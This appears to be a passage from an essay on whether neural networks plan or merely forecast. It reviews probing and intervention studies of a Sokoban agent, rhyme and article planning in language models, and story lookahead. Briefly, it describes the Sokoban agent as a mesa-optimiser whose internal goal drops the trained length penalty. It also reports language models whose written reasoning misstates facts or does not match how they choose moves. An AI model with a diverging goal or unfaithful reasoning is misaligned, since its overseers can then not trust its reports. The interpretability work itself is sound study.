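Sokoban is hard because mistakes can be permanent. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. In the version Bush and colleagues used, each level is an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The player gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.01 points with every move.

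The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Each layer updates a square's numbers using that square, its neighbours and a coarse summary of the whole grid. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, then outputs a preference for each action and an estimate of future reward. Its activity carries over to the next move.

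Bush and colleagues trained the agent on rewards alone for 250 million moves. They gave it no explicit world model and did not train it to predict the next board. It still solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen. This rules out a stored table of successors, which would have had no entries for those boards. The network could still have computed successor features afresh from each board.

### Two expectations about the agent's own behaviour

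For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction of the agent's next entry and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. In both cases, "never" was a possible answer.

Both labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, as successor features do. Take as a feature the event that the agent enters square *q* moving in direction *d*. Its successor feature is

$$\psi_{q,d}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}(\text{agent enters }q\text{ moving }d\text{ at step }t)\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right]$$

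where the state *s* includes both the board and the network's memory of the game so far. Sokoban involves no chance, and after training the agent always takes the action it prefers most. The label is therefore "never" exactly when all four directions have a value of zero. If γ is below 0.5, the direction with the largest value is always the next one, because the next entry then counts for more than all later entries together.

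With a higher γ, the direction with the highest value can differ from the correct label. Suppose the agent enters a square moving right after 3 moves, and moving down after 8 and 12 moves. With γ at 0.97, "right" has a value of 0.91 and "down" has 0.78 + 0.69 = 1.47, although the correct label is "right". With γ at 0.4, "right" has a much higher value than "down". The same construction works for boxes. An agent that held only successor features with a short enough horizon would therefore contain everything the probes were meant to detect.

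The probes did very well. The table shows their macro F1, averaged from the scores that Bush and colleagues give for each label.

| What the probe reads | Agent's next entry | Next push of a box |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3-by-3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| A 3-by-3 patch of layer 2 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A wider view roughly doubled the scores of the probes trained on the board, but barely improved those trained on the network. The network had evidently gathered information from across the board and stored it at the relevant square. But beating a probe that uses only one square of the board is weak evidence of planning, since a single square doesn't even show where the agent is. Any network that computed likely routes from the whole board would beat that probe, whether or not it compared those routes.

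### Extra passes before the first move

The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often with a few errors. To see how these paths developed, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps in 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra passes. The probes' scores rose over those passes in every layer.

The score measures how well the decoded arrows match what the agent later does. Bush and colleagues interpret it as the quality of the plan, but the score would also improve for a successor representation (SR) computed by iteration.

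A more demanding test used levels with a corridor. One box and its target are next to each other at the corridor's entrance, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent immediately pushes the nearby box onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish the level. Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any extra moves spent standing still. To solve at least half at the other lengths, it needed one such move for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14.

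In the examples with the longest corridor, the decoded path at first led the agent to push the box onto the nearby target. Over the next passes, another path grew backwards from the far end. When this second path reached the entrance, the agent changed its first move and pushed the box aside.

A forecast alone cannot explain this change. An agent that acts at once blocks the corridor, and an SR of that behaviour would predict the blocked corridor however long the calculation ran. But a search one choice deep might explain it. The agent would compute expected visits separately for "push the box onto the target" and "push the box aside", then pick the better option, and it would also need more passes for longer corridors. The corridor test is therefore good evidence that the agent evaluates something, but it cannot show whether the evaluation goes deeper than the next choice.

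The decoded path did not always update when a level changed during play. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across the route of a box, the path switched to a detour in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the path changed in three examples and stayed the same in two. The researchers suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops revising them. Either an outdated plan or an outdated forecast would explain the two failures. The levels were handpicked, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often the path updates in general.

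Bush and colleagues removed the agent's figure from the board, so it could not move any boxes. The correct forecast for every square was then that no box would ever move, yet the network still formed paths from boxes to targets. This looks more like a procedure for connecting boxes with targets than a forecast of behaviour. However, every training board had contained a player, so even a network that only predicted behaviour might have kept producing these paths.

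### Rewriting the decoded path

Bush and colleagues next tried to change the agent's route by changing what the probes read. They designed two sets of levels with a short and a long way to the same result, and the agent normally took the short one. The two ways were paths for the agent in one set and routes for a box in the other. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

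Adding a probe's weights for one answer to the network's activity at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route at every move. They also added the weights for the required direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had set off that way. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

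Interventions in the final layer led the agent to take the long path in 98.8 per cent of cases and to push the box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random lists of similar size produced these results in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases. The agent therefore uses the information that the probes decode. But a system that only multiplies forecasts by rewards would also change its choice, as the rat does when an experimenter lowers its expected visits to L.

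A further experiment is more informative because it changed a later step and looked for an effect on an earlier one. It used 200 corridor levels, and the agent solved none of them without extra time. Bush and colleagues added the direction in which the agent would have to enter the corridor, but didn't change how the network represented the box in the way. In many cases the agent then pushed the box aside and solved the level. This worked well in the middle layer but less well in the final layer, where editing the direction of the box was more effective.

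Changing one step thus led the network to change an earlier step to fit. A search would do this, but so might a network that had learned which moves tend to occur together. In solved games, an agent doesn't block a corridor just before entering it, so a network that completes familiar patterns could add the missing push without comparing two futures. To decide between these explanations, researchers have to look at how the network builds its paths.

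### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this for another DRC agent of the same size. They inspected each of its 96 channels instead of training probes. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole board. They found 59 "path channels", most of which stand for a single direction. If the channel for "box moves right" is active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right from there.

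Some of these channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others about 10 to 50. This split matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-range channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and then a short-range channel represents it. The network therefore keeps some information about order, which a single row of an SR loses. However, two sets of successor features with different discount factors could preserve some of the same information.

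When the network receives a board, its input connections start paths by activating a few squares beside the boxes, the targets and the agent. Small sets of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen the paths one square at a time. Some kernels extend a path forward from a box, in the direction of the push, and others extend it backward from a target, towards squares from which a box could arrive. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

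Together these weights contain part of a one-step model, because they encode which square follows from a move in each direction. The agent learned this without being given an explicit world model. But the recurrent network of Fang and colleagues also uses a one-step model to compute an SR, so the presence of such a model does not distinguish search from prediction. The backward growth is also ambiguous, because a network can compute an SR's column for a target by spreading activity backwards from that target. The column lists the expected visits to the target from every other place.

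Another result fits the predictive account particularly well. On boards much larger than those in training, the activity faded before a path was complete. In a zigzag level of adjustable size, the agent failed whenever the grid was more than 15 squares wide. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the path by 1.2 let it solve versions up to 25 squares wide. In Fang and colleagues' network, raising the gain likewise extends the prediction without new learning.

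### Removing the stored path

To test whether the agent needs this information, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute their activity from the current board and the other channels, but it lost whatever the selected channels had built up over time. The table shows how much the agent's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell.

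| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6 per cent |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3 per cent |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5 per cent |

Erasing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels, so the harm did not come simply from disturbing a large part of the network. The ablation supports the view that the agent relies on paths it develops from step to step. It does not settle what kind of calculation produces them, because the agent would also rely on them if they were a successor representation still being computed.

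Directly changing the channels gave a similar result. In 10,000 positions, the researchers altered the activity to try to make the agent take a different action. For box movement, this succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time with the channels and 82.5 per cent with probes. For the agent's own movement, it succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time with the channels and 20.7 per cent with probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the path, the weakness of probes described at the start.

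### Pruning and competition

The network can also remove a path it has started to build. Walls produce negative activity in the path channels. When a path runs into a wall, the kernels that extended the path carry this negative activity back along it, square by square, until the path disappears.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20-by-20 grid. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, because the kernels for that are stronger, and after another turn it met a wall. Negative activity then spread back from the wall and weakened the path at the junction. The other branch then grew and connected with the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network produced a path straight through the wall.

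They repeated this intervention at suitable moments in 512 levels. In long-range channels, it prevented the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases. In short-range channels it did so in only 48.9 per cent, partly because negative activity there also has other functions.

Some of the network's connections make alternative routes compete. On a board with two equally long routes for a box, one right then down and the other down then right, both were visible in the network's activity on the first move. The channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active.

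These two mechanisms are much harder to reconcile with an iterated SR. Fang and colleagues' calculation has no negative terms, so each pass can only add expected visits, and a path that has appeared cannot disappear while the calculation runs. The calculation also has only one possible end point. If the agent takes each of two routes half the time, both stay in the result with equal weight, and if it always takes the same one, the other never appears.

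The DRC agent instead builds a route, removes it because of what lies at its end, and keeps one of two active routes. A predictor could imitate this by revising its estimate of the agent's policy during the calculation. But if it did so because a route turned out to be blocked, it would be evaluating the route. Neither Bush and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues compare their findings with an SR, so the conclusion that pruning and competition favour search is an inference from how a network iterates an SR and from the mechanism they describe.

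The comparison between routes is crude, however. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that longer paths have weaker activity, as discounting or a penalty for each move would require. The network usually prefers short routes only because they connect sooner. To show this, the researchers gave the network two partly finished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the long path had three squares missing and the short one had two, the network chose the short path.

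An SR would not depend on the starting point in this way, because its iteration reaches the same result from any initial activity. The experiment is therefore further evidence against an SR, but it also shows that the agent does not weigh routes by the reward they will bring. The agent prefers routes that connect without hitting a wall and, among those, routes that connect sooner. Since these are consequences of the route, the process counts as search in the sense used here, though the agent compares only a small part of what matters about each route.

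Taufeeque and colleagues present the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal by internal search. Such a system's goal may differ from the one its training rewarded, and this agent's goal lacks the penalty for longer routes.

They found path channels and extension kernels in four other networks trained from different starting weights, and clear competition between directions in most of them. Their account does not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes which route wins.

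### A fair baseline for two routes

The most useful missing experiment would compare the decoded paths with a successor representation (SR) computed from the agent's own policy, on boards with two nearly equal routes. The SR has to come from the same frozen network as the decoded paths. Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, stress that an SR becomes obsolete when its policy changes, so one from an earlier stage of training would be too weak a baseline.

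Comparing only the final paths would not show whether the agent had searched, though. The trained agent always takes its preferred action, so a perfect probe and an exact successor representation would agree on every board either way.

The difference should show in the passes before the agent settles on a route. Suppose researchers build 100 boards on which a box can reach its target in six pushes by one route or seven by another, and the agent takes the shorter route on 80 of them. On each of those 80 boards, the exact SR gives the longer route zero weight. A less exact predictor that cannot yet tell the boards apart would weight the shorter and longer routes 80 to 20. As it processed more of the board, its weights would shift towards the route the agent was going to take.

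This second predictor is a serious alternative to search because it would also show both routes early and only one later. Researchers could build it by training a separate network, with the same layers and number of passes, to predict the agent's behaviour from the board. If its early passes matched the agent's, the brief appearance of both routes would not be evidence of search.

A hidden obstacle could help to distinguish search from prediction. Researchers would put a wall near the far end of the shorter route on some boards and record how the decoded routes changed with each pass. If the agent searches as Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the shorter route should first grow and then fade from the wall backwards, while the longer route strengthens. A predictor might also arrive at the longer route, but it would not need to build the blocked route first and then remove it from the wall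 backwards. Cutting the connections that carry the negative activity should leave the agent with the blocked route, even though a forecast of its normal behaviour would give the open one.

### Other agents

Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a Sokoban agent with 24 layers and no recurrence, which keeps no memory of earlier boards. The paths decoded for boxes improved up to about the tenth layer, and those for the agent up to about the sixteenth. Successive layers can refine a path as successive passes do in the DRC agent, so a network does not need recurrence for this.

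Their results for Mini PacMan, in which the agent collects food while ghosts chase it, were less clear. Probes could decode little about the agent's next entry into each square over the whole game, but they could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 moves. The decoded paths often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. The short horizon may mean that the agent plans only a short way ahead, since moving ghosts make long plans less useful, or only that the ghosts make distant visits harder to predict. Bush and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

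Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied recurrent agents that forage in a large simulated world with predators and patches of food that run out. Without an explicit world model, the agents learned to explore systematically, remember patches and behave as if they were planning ahead. The researchers compare this behavior with that of foraging insects and rodents. As in the animal studies, a forager could also look far-sighted because it has a good memory and has learned where it usually goes next. A chess network can also represent future moves that affect its output, though learned preferences sometimes override this look-ahead, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports.

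Language models that play games can write out their look-ahead, but what they write may not reflect how they choose moves. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on a game with a 3-by-3 board. One model wrote a correct-looking plan to force a win and made the best move, but the same text misstated which pieces were on the board. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that models wrote what looked like a tree search, while a short-sighted calculation determined their moves.

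The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a network represents a better future than the one it acts on. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three fairly small language models navigate 5-by-5 grids while seeing only the adjacent squares. A linear probe decoded each model's activity into a ranking of the four possible moves by remaining distance to the goal, given what the model had seen so far. In 34 to 58 per cent of positions, the probe picked the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent.

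This ranking is unlikely to come from a forecast of the model's own behaviour. The weakest model reached the goal in only 13 per cent of its runs and looped back and forth in 81 per cent, so its behaviour was a poor guide to the shortest path. The model had apparently computed something about distances, and the probe could use it even around obstacles, where heading straight towards the goal would fail. But when Luo and colleagues pushed the model's activity in the direction the probe read, the effect on its choices was small and inconsistent, unlike that of the same kind of edit in the Sokoban agent.

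## Decoded futures in language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of existing text, so the predictive account is initially more plausible for them than it was for the Sokoban agent. Researchers have also found maps in language models that seem to be purely predictive.

### A hidden graph in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn a successor representation (SR) from the text it was reading. They drew a graph of 15 points in three clusters of five and named each point after an everyday object, such as cake or horse. Every object had four neighbours, and a few links joined the clusters. Llama 3 70B then read a random walk of 401 objects, written as a plain list, and predicted each object from the ones before it. The names changed on each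 of the 20 runs, so the model could not have known the graph from its training.

Llama was right 24.3 per cent of the time, close to the best expected score of 25 per cent. Even someone who knew the whole graph could not expect to do better, because the walk moves to each of four neighbours with equal probability. Guessing among all 15 objects would give about 7 per cent.

Demircan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see how Llama represented the graph. This second network rewrites a model's activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once. For each object, they looked for the feature that best matched the object's column in the SR. The average correlation reached 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the transition matrix. Features also matched the error signal for learning an SR by temporal differences (0.60) much better than they matched the surprise of a learner that counts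 transitions (0.18). Disabling the one feature that best matched the error signal reduced accuracy to 18.9 per cent.

The transition matrix was the only rival map they tested, and it is a weak one. With their discount factor of 0.99, the SR of this graph mostly reflects the clusters. Across all pairs of objects, a table recording only whether two objects belong to the same cluster would have a correlation of 0.94 with the exact SR and 0.73 with the transition matrix. A count of how often objects appear within three steps of each other would have a correlation of 0.95 with the SR. Almost any smoothed map of the graph would therefore match the SR better than the transition matrix does, even if it did not add up discounted visits.

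The error signal is also ambiguous. It includes the difference between the SR's rows for two successive objects, so it is large when the walk enters a new cluster. A feature that detects a change of cluster would therefore match it. A probe could also identify the objects that link clusters, so Llama's map held more than cluster membership, but any good record of neighbours would contain this information.

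Disabling the feature reduced the share of Llama's predictions that named a true neighbour from about 97 per cent (24.3 out of a possible 25) to about 76 per cent. This shows that the feature helped Llama predict the next step, but a transition matrix would be enough for that. In two games with rewards, Demircan and colleagues also disabled unrelated features as a control, but they report no such control for the graph. They call for tests in other language models. Their results are good evidence that Llama builds a map from what it reads, with no reward and no sign of search, but weaker evidence that the map is a successor representation (SR).

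### Random walks with a fixed destination

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* avoids the problem of rival maps by using a world whose probabilities are known exactly. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small networks trained from scratch on walks across a grid. In the simplest version, a walker takes 20 steps and must end where it started, and all such paths are equally likely. If the walker is at (*x*, *y*) with τ steps left, the probability that it moves left is

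$$P(\text{left})=\frac14\left(1+\frac{x+y}{\tau}\right)\left(1+\frac{x-y}{\tau}\right)$$

At (3, 1) with 12 steps left, this gives 0.39, while the probability of moving right is 0.14. The walker has no preference for home. It appears to be heading there because most of the paths that can still end at home begin with a step in that direction.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict these moves as well as possible. After the first stage of processing, their activity consisted mostly of three numbers: the average horizontal and vertical displacement per step, and the logarithm of the time elapsed. These give the walker's position and the time, which determine the probabilities of all its later moves. The networks obtained them with little computation, by averaging all the moves so far so that opposite moves cancelled out.

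In another version, obstacles gave three positions the same next-step probabilities but different futures after that. The transformers still represented the positions differently. Here the difference is a by-product of the averaging, but someone who found it in a language model might take it for planning, since the information is useful only for later tokens. Recurrent networks predicted equally well without isolating position and time in a separate stage, so the form of the map depends on the type of network as well as on the task.

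### "An" before "accountant"

Evidence that a model plans has to show more than a predictive map, and the clearest attempt tests planning over a very short distance, from an article to the noun that follows it. Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 descriptions of professions and objects to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and checked which article each model wrote next. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" needs "an" before "accountant".

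Most of the nouns take "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would score well overall. Hanna and Ameisen therefore scored the two articles separately. All the models got more than 80 per cent of the "a" cases right. On the "an" cases, the two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) always failed, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes succeeded, and the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

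They then traced the computation with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but stand in for part of each layer. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that promote "an". When they set the noun features to zero, the probability of "an" fell. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying its noun features by five sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. When "a" was correct, neither zeroing nor multiplying the noun features had much effect, presumably because "a" is the default.

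Hanna and Ameisen found evidence against two simpler explanations. One is that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When they changed the noun features while holding all later features fixed, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that most of it was indirect. The other is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. They found similar features when models had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", where a single stored unit is less plausible.

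### Averaging over nouns

Neither test rules out a third explanation, which needs no goal. Suppose the model gives "accountant" a probability of 0.7 and "bookkeeper" 0.3. To predict the next word well, it only has to add up the nouns that take each article:

$$P(\text{an})=\sum_{n\text{ takes "an"}}P(n)=0.7$$

The model can predict "a" or "an" by averaging over possible nouns without settling on either one, just as an agent with a successor representation can value a state without choosing a route. Removing "accountant" from the average lowers the probability of "an", and giving it more weight raises it. Averaging also needs intermediate features to convert nouns into articles, so it would also produce the result of the test in which later features are held fixed. This objection is an inference from what next-word prediction requires, and Hanna and Ameisen do not discuss it.

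In a further experiment, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the wrong article and recorded which noun followed. A model that averages over possible futures should switch to "bookkeeper" after "a", while one that had already selected "accountant" might write it anyway. The best models still wrote the expected noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, which Hanna and Ameisen interpret as a possible sign of a strong goal.

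The same experiment with verbs makes this doubtful. The smallest models could not choose "is" when it was needed, but they almost always kept the correct number after a wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which chose the verb well, often changed the number to fit the wrong verb. Keeping the expected word is therefore weak evidence that the word influenced what came before it.

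A better test would use sentences in which the likeliest noun and the likeliest article disagree.

| Probabilities of the nouns | Averaging over nouns | Choosing the likeliest noun first |
|---|---|---|
| accountant 0.7, bookkeeper 0.3 | "an" is likelier, at 0.7 | "an" |
| accountant 0.4, bookkeeper 0.3, cashier 0.3 | "a" is likelier, at 0.6 | "an" |

Researchers would have to measure the noun probabilities in a sentence where no article precedes the noun, such as "The name of this profession is". Measuring them after "a" and "an" would be circular, because the probabilities of "an" followed by each noun must add up to the probability of "an" whichever method the model uses.

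If the model wrote "an" in the second case, it would have selected a noun early. That would count as a plan, by the definition used here, only if the model selected the noun because of what it led to. Researchers could test this by adding an unfamiliar requirement later in the sentence that only "bookkeeper" can meet. In a model that searches, the features for "accountant" should appear first and then fade when the requirement rules the word out, as blocked routes do in the Sokoban network.

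### Rhymes at a distance

In a rhyming couplet, more words separate a possible plan from its result. The best-known evidence comes from experiments Anthropic published in 2025 on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the experimenters suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

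*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 25 poems from the same Anthropic work, injecting the feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. The Anthropic team found features for the coming rhyme in only about half of the poems. A search would need two candidate words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", but so would a forecast that gives both endings a good chance. It would be evidence of search if the model chose one word because it allowed a better line.

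Maar and colleagues looked for the same effects in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the activity pushed towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

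Steering also changed the middle of the line, and Maar and colleagues tested whether the new words set up the new rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. In ordinary couplets, every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. The rate was about the same when the line had been steered to a new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified the features for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But the words before the new rhyme did not make it more likely. With the steering still on, a model produced the new rhyme equally often from a line written for that rhyme and from its original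 line.

The features explained this result by showing that the rhyme had little influence on most of the second line. The model retrieved the sound it needed from the earlier text only near the end. Exceptions included a feature for "night" that led the 14-billion-parameter model to write "in the night", but even this model seldom prepared more than a short phrase. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while they compared the lines, which could hide a modest contribution from the words themselves.

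Even if a decoded future contributes to the choice of the next word, this does not require a plan, because the model can use averages over whole lines. Suppose that after "Soaring above" a model normally writes "where" with probability 0.8 and "bathed" with probability 0.2, and that 5 per cent of lines that continue with "where" end in "-ight", compared with 40 per cent of those with "bathed". If the line has to end in "-ight", the weights become 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for "where" and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for "bathed", so "bathed" is now twice as likely. A model can learn such associations from poems without constructing and comparing complete lines.

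### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Much of the dispute concerns the line break. Changing the activity at the last word of the first line is a bit like changing the word itself, so it would affect even a model that looks back for the rhyme only when it has to produce one. The line break has no sound of its own, so a model that uses rhyme information stored there must have moved that information forward before starting the second line. Maar and colleagues could steer all their models at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

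Ma and Rui found the same in Gemma 3 27B by transplanting activity between five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". In the early layers, transplanting the activity at the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30, this stopped working and transplanting the activity at the line break began to change the rhyme instead, with a peak success rate of 63 per cent. With only five pairs, the uncertainty is large (48 to 78 per cent), but the shift in position was clear in all five.

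Five attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another, accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, two of the models in which transplants at the line break had almost no effect, kept using the last word itself. The Llama model is the largest of the three, so size alone does not explain the difference.

The heads in Gemma copy the sound of a word already in the text. This information helps predict the end of the next line, but a model can have it without having chosen an ending. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that a model represented specific endings, because neither word had appeared in the poem.

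In September 2026, Jacopin reported a stress test of the Anthropic result on four small open models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, he injected a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break and let the model write the next line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the injection affected only that token and did not redirect the rhyme. The typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original rhyme.

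That experiment could have failed because Jacopin injected the wrong features. He therefore also replaced all the activity at the line break, in every layer, with activity from a poem that differed only in the last word of the line just finished. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, which is not a significant difference. The test could detect a rate of about 1.4 per cent.

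Jacopin concludes that he did not recover a plan at the line break in models of this size, and leaves open whether larger models have one. His result fits the other studies well. Gemma 2 2B does not use the line break for its rhymes, but two larger Gemma models do, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku does too. A model can still write good couplets if it looks back for the rhyme only at the last moment.

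### Events in a story

Researchers can look much further ahead in a story than in a line of verse. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) studied 2,000 stories by four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, which were given only the instruction "Write a long story". Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each as a change in a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world, or in more than one of these. Human judges checked a sample of 30 stories and accepted about 92 per cent of the events.

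At the end of each event, probes were used to predict the labels of later events from the model's activity. In all four models, for at least four events ahead, the probes did better than a guess based on how common each label was. However, much of this success could come from information in the story so far. If two characters have just quarrelled, any reader can expect more changes in their relationship.

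Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on a separate model's numerical summaries of the same text, much like the probes of the raw board in Sokoban. The probes of the original model's activity were significantly better than both main text predictors only for the very next event, and a better text predictor might have closed that gap. For later events, there was no reliable sign that the activity revealed more than the text did.

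The researchers then tried to change the stories by pushing the model's activity, at every token, along the direction a probe used to predict changes in relationships. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a moderately strong push raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and a push the other way lowered it by 24. The probes had predicted events best in Gemma-4-31B, but strong pushes in either direction reduced that model's share of relationship events and often made the text break down.

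Jung and colleagues changed the activity throughout the story, so their success in OLMo may only mean that they made relationships a more likely subject at every point. It does not show that the model represented a particular event in advance. To test that, they would have to change the activity once, at the end of an earlier event, and check whether both the later event and the steps leading to it changed.
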